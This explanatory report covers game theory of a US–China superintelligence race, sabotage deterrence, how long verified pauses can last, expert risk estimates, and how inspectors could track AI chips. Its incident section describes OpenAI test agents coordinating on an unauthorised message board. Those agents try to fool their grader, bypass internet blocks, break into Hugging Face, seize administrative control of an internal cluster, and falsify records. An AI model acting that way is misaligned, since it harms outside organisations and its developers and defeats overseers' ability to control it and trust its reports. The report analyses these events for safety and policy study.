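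The two jobs also call for different behaviour from the state under inspection. A state that hopes to cheat will hide what it can, while one that only fears being cheated gains by letting inspectors in, since its rival might otherwise race out of suspicion. False alarms are especially harmful in the second case, because a wrong accusation can start a race between two states that were both complying, at a time when racing is most dangerous.

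Openness can also expose secrets, which is why talks fail in the AI Futures Project's scenarios. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman, however, expect ASI to be an easier case than military AI in general, because a project would need enormous data centres, which a country could keep separate from its military computers. They concede that control would become harder if developers could train across many sites or with far less compute.

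If two racing states were almost certain to lose control, a state would do better to hold back even after its rival had started, so neither deterrence nor reassurance would be needed to keep it from racing. In the example with *p* = 0.5, holding back is better when *q* exceeds about 91 percent, because 55(1 − *q*) then falls below 5.

### How general the switch is

Other modellers find the same switch under different assumptions. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either has accelerated. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The game is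 a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game if *c* is the larger. With *A* = 100, *B* = 10 and *x* = 0.3, for instance, the switch comes at *c* = 18. Accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because the cost *c* is then due in any case.

Abraham and colleagues also study countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. A country can then punish cheating in later rounds, but only if it can detect the cheating. Using another set of models, Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that accumulate before AGI arrives could also create conditions for cooperation.

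Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, locate the switch more precisely. They extend the Oxford model by letting an uncontrolled ASI be much worse than defeat. Each state either pauses, which they treat as perfectly safe, or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs *C*. The authors find four "worlds":

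- In Preemption, both states race because they fear defeat more than catastrophe.
- In Trust, each will pause if the other does, which is the assurance game.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause whatever the other does.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind it races, hoping to overtake.

In the model, when two equally capable states compete in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology (*σ* = 0.1), a mutual pause is stable only if an uncontrolled ASI is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good (*C* = 1.6, the border between Preemption and Trust). A state would pause alone only if an uncontrolled ASI is nearly nine times as bad as victory is good (*C* = 8.9, the border between Trust and Safe Harmony). If the winner gains only 70 percent as much over the loser, the threshold for a stable mutual pause drops to about 0.8. More uncertainty about whether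 anyone can build ASI also favours a pause.

A large gap between the states makes their interests diverge. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning an even contest, it will pause at any *C* above about 1, even against a rival that races. The state behind it will not pause until *C* reaches about 3.7. Between these values, the leader pauses, which gives the other state a better chance of winning if it races.

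A state that pauses in this model can still win the race later, so these thresholds apply to a slower and safer route to ASI and do not show that states would accept a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the conditions for a moratorium are closer to being met, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, mostly in Western countries, but are weak evidence of how the leaders of America and China weigh catastrophe against losing the race. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

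### When the two states disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the risks alike, and Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective fact. Both groups leave the case where beliefs differ to later research. The worked example gives some idea of what would change in that case.

Suppose that a worried state believes the higher risks (*p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.7) and a confident state believes the lower ones (*p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.4). The worried state does not want to cheat, but it knows that the confident state expects a payoff of 80 from cheating and 60 from complying. Friendly assurances won't help, because the worried state needs to know that the confident one faces at least a 43 percent chance of being caught and answered. Inspectors therefore have to deter the confident state in order to reassure the worried one, so a treaty must be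 strict enough to deter whichever party is less afraid.

Extreme fear on one side makes cheating harder to deter. If the worried state puts *q* at 92 percent, it expects 4.4 from answering a cheat by racing and 5 from doing nothing, so it will do nothing. A confident rival that understands this can cheat openly, and no rate of detection will deter it. The worried state would need another way to respond, such as economic sanctions or sabotage.

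Two worried states can also end up racing because each mistakes the other for a confident one and expects it to cheat, though neither would. Better evidence about the danger could help them as much as inspectors in data centres, provided both governments had examined it and each knew the other had. Announcing their fears would not be enough, because a confident state that planned to cheat would make the same announcement.

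### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different response to cheating. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe a situation in which rivals sabotage any country's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, much as in the sabotage trajectory of MIRI's comparison. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

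Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage has to succeed while the system is still being built. If it does succeed, it is safer than racing in response. In the worked example, a second racer raises the chance of losing control from 20 to 40 percent, while successful sabotage stops the only project that could cause it. A state too frightened to join a race might still carry out a threat of sabotage.

To extend the example, suppose a state whose project is sabotaged is left with 40. With *p* = 0.2, racing is worth less than restraint only if sabotage succeeds at least half the time. For sabotage to succeed, the rival must notice the project in time, be willing to act, and have an attack that works. If each of these is 80 percent likely given the ones before, sabotage succeeds only about 51 percent of the time. A fall in any of these probabilities would make cheating profitable again.

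Critics have focused on whether states would notice a rival's progress in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this progress would be harder to observe than the strategy's supporters admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers could identify the critical threshold before a superintelligence arrives. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a government can tell a nuclear attack from anything else, whereas AI development has no such moment. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees that the red lines are unclear and adds that states could not monitor them. It also doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a rival's progress.

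Katzke and Futerman observe that an ASI project would be very hard to hide, which partly answers this objection. Large data centres are visible from space. But satellite images don't show how close a project is to superintelligence, because that also depends on its algorithms. A government that waits for clear signs may act too late, while one that acts on faint signs may bomb an ordinary commercial data centre and start the war it hoped to prevent.

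In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. In their view, capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival, and they look to stabilising measures to manage that impulse. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents the original strategy as essentially a forecast of what frightened powers will do.

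The reply is persuasive as a forecast, since states often act on suspicion and poor observation would not remove the threat of sabotage. But it does not answer the objection, which was that poor observation would make the threat less accurate. A policy that depends on striking at the right moment needs good information about the rival's project, and an inspection agreement would be one of the few peaceful ways to get it.

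### How long an agreement can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also examines the time available to respond. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source disappears as the gap closes.

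In Gan's model, neither country advances during a mutual pause, but both keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore runs faster. It would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it began on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The time available to catch a cheat shrinks as the pause continues, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

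If monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average, the chance of catching a secret project within a window of *w* months is

1 − *e*^(−*mw*)

where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. The rate needed for deterrence follows from the same reasoning as the 43 percent in the worked example. Gan sets a successful secret advance at 3.2, cooperation at 2.5 and a mutual race at 1.0, so inspectors must catch a cheat with probability 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. As the window shrinks, that takes more and more monitoring. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperation, and in Gan's baseline that limit arrives after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it means that no agreement can start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable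 and lasts 25.5 months at the original cost.

All of these fall well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, which Gan uses as the test case. Their length depends on how fast compute grows, so a treaty that also limited new chips would extend them. Rivals that are closer in compute have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the baseline cost.

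Inspections strong enough to deter a rational government may still be too weak when the outcome is terminal. If inspectors catch 32 percent of secret projects, a rational government should not cheat, but one that miscalculates and cheats anyway will succeed about 68 percent of the time. That risk may be tolerable for an ordinary treaty. Holding the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would require a monitoring intensity of ln(10), or about 2.3, which is about six times the 0.383 that deterrence requires.

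Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and treats the dates as consequences of those choices. The level of risk matters most. The baseline game uses fairly mild risks, but in the scenario behind it, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that level, the leader would rather wait than race in response to cheating, so its threat to race is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the risk enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk of a race to 28 percent, the threat is credible immediately, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the countries stop paying for adequate monitoring within days.

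## Incidents with real systems and expert estimates of the risk

Gan had to assume a probability that a race ends in catastrophe. Evidence for a better estimate comes from incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' wishes, and from what informed people expect later systems to do.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task by itself. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill by giving each agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant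 to release.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the ones that reasoned longest contributed most to the incident.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The three investigators came from METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also found that the agents divided up the work and that one agent handed out hundreds of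 assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that they were looking for ready-made solutions. OpenAI's grader did not make that check, and the attack did not raise the agents' score.

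Some agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but still aimed to get the solution. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. A reader pointed out in the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* that at least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

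By 13 July the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of source code. Many runs had stopped on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Other agents turned to OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face announced the attack on it servers on 16 July. On 19 July the agents in OpenAI's network gained full administrative control of a cluster of research computers, and a security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, and it told the public the next day. OpenAI says in its technical report that the incident did not affect its customers' data.

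OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI removed their access and made repairs, then resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for that response did not understand the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In *AI 2027*, a safety team collects its evidence in a memo and a committee votes on it, but nobody at OpenAI put the evidence together during the almost eight weeks between the first sighting and the discovery of the attack.

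The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI confined it mostly to one week, which excluded the later attack on the company's own network, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators could not query the main model. They had over a thousand very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI, so they relied on AI to read them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack and accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the *Brief independent investigation*. One AI reader failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. The findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence that they did nothing worse.

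### How far the agents got

Christiano compares the incident with an attempted takeover because the agents took similar steps in a similar order. They cheated to get high scores, tried to defeat the grading when they expected it to catch them, and ended up controlling part of the company's network. However, they did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. He called the harm from this and similar events "very small-scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, but he thinks the same failure in a much more powerful system could be irreversible.

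The investigators' findings support him on the missing steps. The agents falsified parts of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts, but these were small, easily spotted attempts to fool the automated grader. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating involved a single agent that altered a test or looked at an answer file. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with that, the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. This figure describes distance rather than probability, since the remaining steps could be much harder than the earlier ones. She thinks the next step would be a group of agents that secretly keeps itself running inside an AI company, and she expected models to be capable of that by early 2027. The July agents made little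 effort to hide from people, so a later group that did hide might not give such a clear warning.

Some commentators interpret the incident more mildly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists other mitigating factors: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, and OpenAI had removed some guardrails and may have set up the test environment badly. Another reader on LessWrong blamed ExploitGym, because perhaps 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so an agent cannot get a good score honestly.

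These factors help to explain why the agents turned to hacking, but they had already begun breaking rules in more ordinary work. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task needed files from the internet, which OpenAI had blocked, and tried to get around the block. Four days later, another agent left a note asking others for a missing data file, and the first message board grew out of such notes. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Replacing ExploitGym would remove one trigger, but the agents' underlying tendency to break rules would remain.

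Other test agents reached real systems in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. METR meanwhile documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

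| Step in the takeover scenarios | Evidence from the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue aims that nobody gave them | Yes, mostly as a means to a better score |
| Agents work together against their developer's rules | Yes, about 1,200 of them |
| Agents break into outside organisations | Yes |
| Agents control part of their developer's network | Yes, until staff intervened |
| Agents falsify records | Partly, in small trials aimed at a grader |
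| Agents set out to deceive or disable human overseers | Rare signs of deception only |
| Agents keep running in secret after discovery | None |
| Agents recruit people and build up resources of their own | None |
| Humans try to regain control and fail permanently | None |

The Hugging Face incident was probably a "deviation" on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. OpenAI contained it soon after noticing it, and neither company's account suggests damage anywhere near $1.4 billion.

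How much the incident should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely it was in a world heading for a takeover than in any other. If it was twice as likely, it doubles the odds of a takeover. A person who started at 20 percent, or odds of one to four, should move to 33 percent, while a person who started at 1 percent should move to about 2 percent. The two can agree on everything that happened in July and still have very different estimates of the risk.

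### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Multiplying the chances of successive steps, as in the invented calculation for *AI 2027*, can also produce an actual estimate of the risk. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained this method in a 2022 talk at Harvard. The talk summarised his 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070.

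| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
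| Such systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. These figures are dated, but they show where the disagreements lie. Someone who now considers the first two steps settled and keeps his other figures gets about 10 percent. The remaining doubt is almost entirely about whether developers can align these systems and whether people can stop the ones that go wrong. The July incident bears on both questions, but it caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage specified in the fourth step.

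The result is sensitive to small changes. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises it to 12 percent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to just under 2 percent. Few people can say whether they are 40 or 50 percent confident in such a step, so the method cannot give a precise answer.

Each step also has a condition that is easy to forget. The fifth step, which can sound far-fetched by itself, assumes that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Damage on that scale would raise the chance of the fifth step because it would show that the systems were powerful, but it would also lower it by alarming governments. Anyone who ignores these conditions is estimating different probabilities, and their product means little. The chain also covers only one family of routes. Gradual disempowerment, which does not require power-seeking AI,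 would add to the total risk.

### Current estimates and their conditions

Kokotajlo's estimates depend on what governments do. He told 80,000 Hours that loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, and that there is about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under Plan A.

These figures can be combined. Let *a* be the probability that governments adopt Plan A and *x* the probability of catastrophe if they don't. The overall risk is

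*a* × 0.15 + (1 − *a*) × *x*

If *x* is 60 percent, as an illustration of "more likely than not", the overall risk is 58 percent with a 5 percent chance that governments adopt Plan A and 51 percent with a 20 percent chance, the two ends of the range Plan A gives. On these numbers, adopting Plan A would cut the danger by three quarters, but the plan hardly changes the forecast because governments probably won't adopt it. The calculation also treats loss of control and total catastrophe as the same event, which Kokotajlo did not say.

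Christiano's best-known estimate is also conditional, giving "something like a coin flip" for a takeover if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the true probability is much lower because he expects more caution than that, but he still calls the risk under realistic policies exceptionally high and gives no figure. El Diario de Sonora reported the coin flip as his estimate for the next few years and left out the condition.

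*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the same month, gives a different number. Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. This is an estimate of what an AI could do, not of the chance of a takeover, since a system with that ability might be aligned and a misaligned one might fail.

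The research group AI Impacts conducted the broadest survey, questioning 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within the next hundred years. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 14.4 percent. Without the time limit, the median was still 5 percent, but it rose to 10 percent when the question specified that the cause was human inability to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The professional forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's study made the same mistake.

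The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term predictions, debated long-term risks. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts expected a system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2030 and the superforecasters around 2035, but it happened in 2025. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on such near-term questions and their views on extinction.

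| Source | Event | Condition or deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Loss of control | The race continues | Over 50% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Total catastrophe | Governments adopt Plan A | About 15% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Developers build as fast and easily as they can | About 50% |
| Patel, reporting Christiano, 2026 | AI that could overthrow the government exists | Within a year, with no slowdown | About 33% |
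| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |

An average of these estimates would not be meaningful because they cover different events, periods and assumptions. Permanent loss of control is a different event from extinction, since humans could lose control and still survive. The deadlines range from one year to a century. Most of the high estimates assume a race, while the low ones account for every policy that governments might adopt.

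Two people can give very different risk estimates without disagreeing. Suppose one puts the risk at 50 percent in an all-out race, and the other puts the overall risk at 10 percent. If both believe that an all-out race has a 20 percent chance of happening and that any slower course is safe, their estimates are consistent, because 0.2 × 0.5 is 10 percent. A government choosing a policy needs the conditional estimates, because the overall estimate already includes a guess about what governments will do.

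### The case against the superintelligence scenarios

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind most of the high estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They argue that after a method is invented, someone has to turn it into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, safety requirements slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect companies and regulators to have time to find failures and correct them.

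Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A highly intelligent system can still have no money, authority or access to machinery. Engineers can already limit what a system is able to do without making it less intelligent, through measures such as audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes. A company would also try a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. In the usual story of an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips, the system misreads its instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a system would fail at ordinary tasks long before anyone gave it the power to do so much damage.

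Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard a superintelligence catastrophe as a speculative risk and oppose drastic measures against it. They argue that restricting who may build AI would leave society dependent on a few developers, which could make a single failure more damaging. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of accident and misuse. In a 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to derive a number. Paul Christiano also knows of no comparable class of events and says that any figure is subjective, but he still wants governments to act immediately.

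An essay published in July 2026 by the magazine Persuasion attacks the scenarios more directly. It argues that intelligence is a loose collection of skills that nobody can measure on a single scale, so it makes little sense to talk of machines passing the human level. It notes that programs that write programs are decades old, and argues that any process of improvement eventually levels off. It dismisses the idea that AI systems will spontaneously develop their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity. It also points out that the same AI might help against pandemics, asteroids and famine, and that holding it back could lead to deaths. Even so, the essay supports testing and approval for the more powerful systems.

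### Replies and possible tests

The slow spread of technology is less reassuring if the danger starts inside an AI company. In *AI 2027* and in Cotra's account, the AI takes over AI research first, and the company has strong reasons to adopt its own system quickly. It does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt the system. Sceptics can answer that research also depends on costly experiments and real-world feedback, which would slow even a very capable AI.

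The July agents obtained administrative control without authorization, so limits on an AI's power are only as strong as the security that enforces them. OpenAI replies that its product guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary engineering can manage the problem, provided companies also apply it to their unreleased models, which are often the most capable.

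Testing a system on small jobs works if its failures show up in those jobs. Kokotajlo objects that some failures may stay hidden until it is too late, because an AI that knows it is misaligned could behave well until it no longer needs to. No incident so far has shown an AI doing this over a long period, but a successful case would look the same as good behaviour, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence against it.

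The Persuasion essay's point about measurement does not affect the main argument, because Christiano's definition of a takeover requires no single scale of intelligence. It concerns who makes the decisions and whether anyone could stop the AI. Improvement must level off, but that is little reassurance unless it does so before AI becomes dangerous. Astral Codex Ten replies that companies give models goals of a kind by training them to succeed at tasks. The July agents behaved this way. They studied the grader without being told to, because they thought it would help them succeed. The essay's strongest point is that safe AI could save many lives, so any long delay could lead to deaths. Plan A also takes this concern seriously.

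In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, and that those systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They still differ on how close the stronger systems are and whether society would have time to adapt.

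Several observations over the next few years could separate the two views:

- **The speed of automated research.** If AI does most of the work at a leading company and progress hardly accelerates, the case for an intelligence explosion becomes much weaker. A severalfold acceleration would be hard to reconcile with the view that experiments and feedback keep progress slow.
- **The effect of repairs.** If cheating is an ordinary engineering fault, it should become rarer in more capable models as companies fix its causes. If Christiano is right, some models will learn to cheat more subtly. A fall in reported incidents would fit both views, so the test needs independent investigators who search for hidden cases.
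- **The target of deception.** Agents that hide from human staff over weeks, or protect themselves from shutdown without a task that calls for it, would supply steps that were missing in July. If much more capable agents, working for long periods with many opportunities, still deceive only automated graders, the sceptics' position becomes stronger.
- **The order in which people grant power.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand proof of reliability before they let AI run anything critical. Companies or armed forces that hand over such control without proof, because a rival has done so, would count against them.

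The Forecasting Research Institute has looked systematically for short-term questions whose answers could narrow the disagreement about AI risk. In a 2024 study, it brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Their median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 20 percent and 0.12 percent respectively, and weeks of discussion barely changed them. The most informative short-term question was whether evaluators would discover, before 2030, an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By the participants' own estimates, the answer would close only a small part of the gap. Much of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030, including how quickly AI would change the world and how well people would respond.

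## Studies of what verification could detect

A government that gives up ASI on condition that its rivals do the same needs to know whether they are complying. Researchers call the state that must show its compliance the prover and the state that checks it the verifier. In a deal between America and China, each would be both prover and verifier. Some claims are much harder to prove than others. One photograph can show that a country has a data centre, but showing that it has no secret ones requires ruling out every place where one could be.

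Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, deliberately assume conditions that make verification hard: developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. They still conclude that states could verify compliance with rules about AI work in data centres after a few years of serious effort, though not today.

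### What inspectors have to establish

To prevent ASI, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what the chips are doing, and what research is under way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been through peer review, break down the questions about chips into four tasks:

- When a developer reports a large model, inspectors confirm that the reported data, code and compute really produced it.
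- They confirm that the model has the required properties, for example that it gives little help with weapons of mass destruction.
- When a data centre reports its large users, they confirm that the reported work accounts for all of its computing time.
- When a state lists its large data centres, they confirm that it has left none out.

The last two tasks matter most under a ban on ASI, because nobody would report a forbidden project. The scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, so it excludes research that needs a few dozen chips or none.

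### Finding the chips

Inspectors can track new chips from the factory. A few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, make them. Under Plan A, the verified slowdown in *AI 2040*, both governments would put auditors in these factories and allow sales only to licensed customers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chipmakers already have to check who their customers are and how well those customers protect the chips from theft, under rules the Trump administration introduced in January 2026.

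Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Inspectors would start from the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC and trace each batch to its current owner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, includes an appendix on ways to locate and monitor such chips.

Export controls show how such tracking can fail. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, which cost about $40,000 each. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median. In September, C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks,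 reported that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and through intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

Treaty inspectors would have an easier job than American customs officers because China would have to declare its chips and let the inspectors count them. But a government that planned to cheat could leave the smuggled chips off its list, and the seller's records would lead only to the intermediary.

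A chip could also report its location by answering a coded message from a server at a known place and signing the answer with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres of the server. Inspectors would not need to enter the building, and they would learn only the chip's rough position. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

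Searching for secret buildings is a weaker method. Satellites can spot a data centre that uses as much power as a city, and Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, estimate that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large sites that states could declare. Anyone cheating would avoid such sites and link many small ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest training run of this kind so far has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that several detection methods together make it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret.

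Ordinary phones and laptops are a smaller worry. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply, and no government could gather that many unnoticed. That percentage would fall if factories made many more of them. At present growth rates, the total computing power of the world's consumer devices would double by the mid-2030s. At about that point, Plan A would limit sales or require chips that cannot train AI.

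### Watching what the chips do

Traffic between chips, unlike their location, shows whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for customers, which engineers call inference. During training, the chips constantly exchange large updates so that each can use the others' results, whereas during inference, mostly text goes in and out.

Inspectors could therefore attach network taps, devices that copy the traffic. They pick some outputs at random and run the same calculation again on a separate computer. If the declared model gives a different result, the data centre was doing something else. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the work is undeclared. The chance that *n* random checks all miss it is

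(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*fn*)

If a fraction *f* of the work is undeclared, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it falls to 5 percent when *f* is about 3/*n*. If 300 checks find nothing, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the work is undeclared, and 10,000 clean checks lower that limit to 0.03 percent. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. Inspectors must still decide whether a program declared as inference really is inference, since a cheat could disguise training as something harmless.

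Another approach is to make training difficult rather than detect it. Engineers would remove the fast network between racks of chips and limit the remaining connections to, say, 10 megabytes a second per rack. That is enough for text, but sending one full update of a model with a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours. Newer training methods that compress the updates and send them less often might reduce the slowdown to a factor of ten, but there is little evidence on how well they work for the largest models. If 0.1 percent of the world's chips remain hidden, inspectors would gain little from slowing the monitored chips more than a thousandfold, because a cheat would use the hidden ones.

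Power meters and similar sensors are a cruder check. A data centre that draws far more electricity than its declared work requires is probably doing undeclared work. Inspectors need to know how much power an honest operator would draw, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

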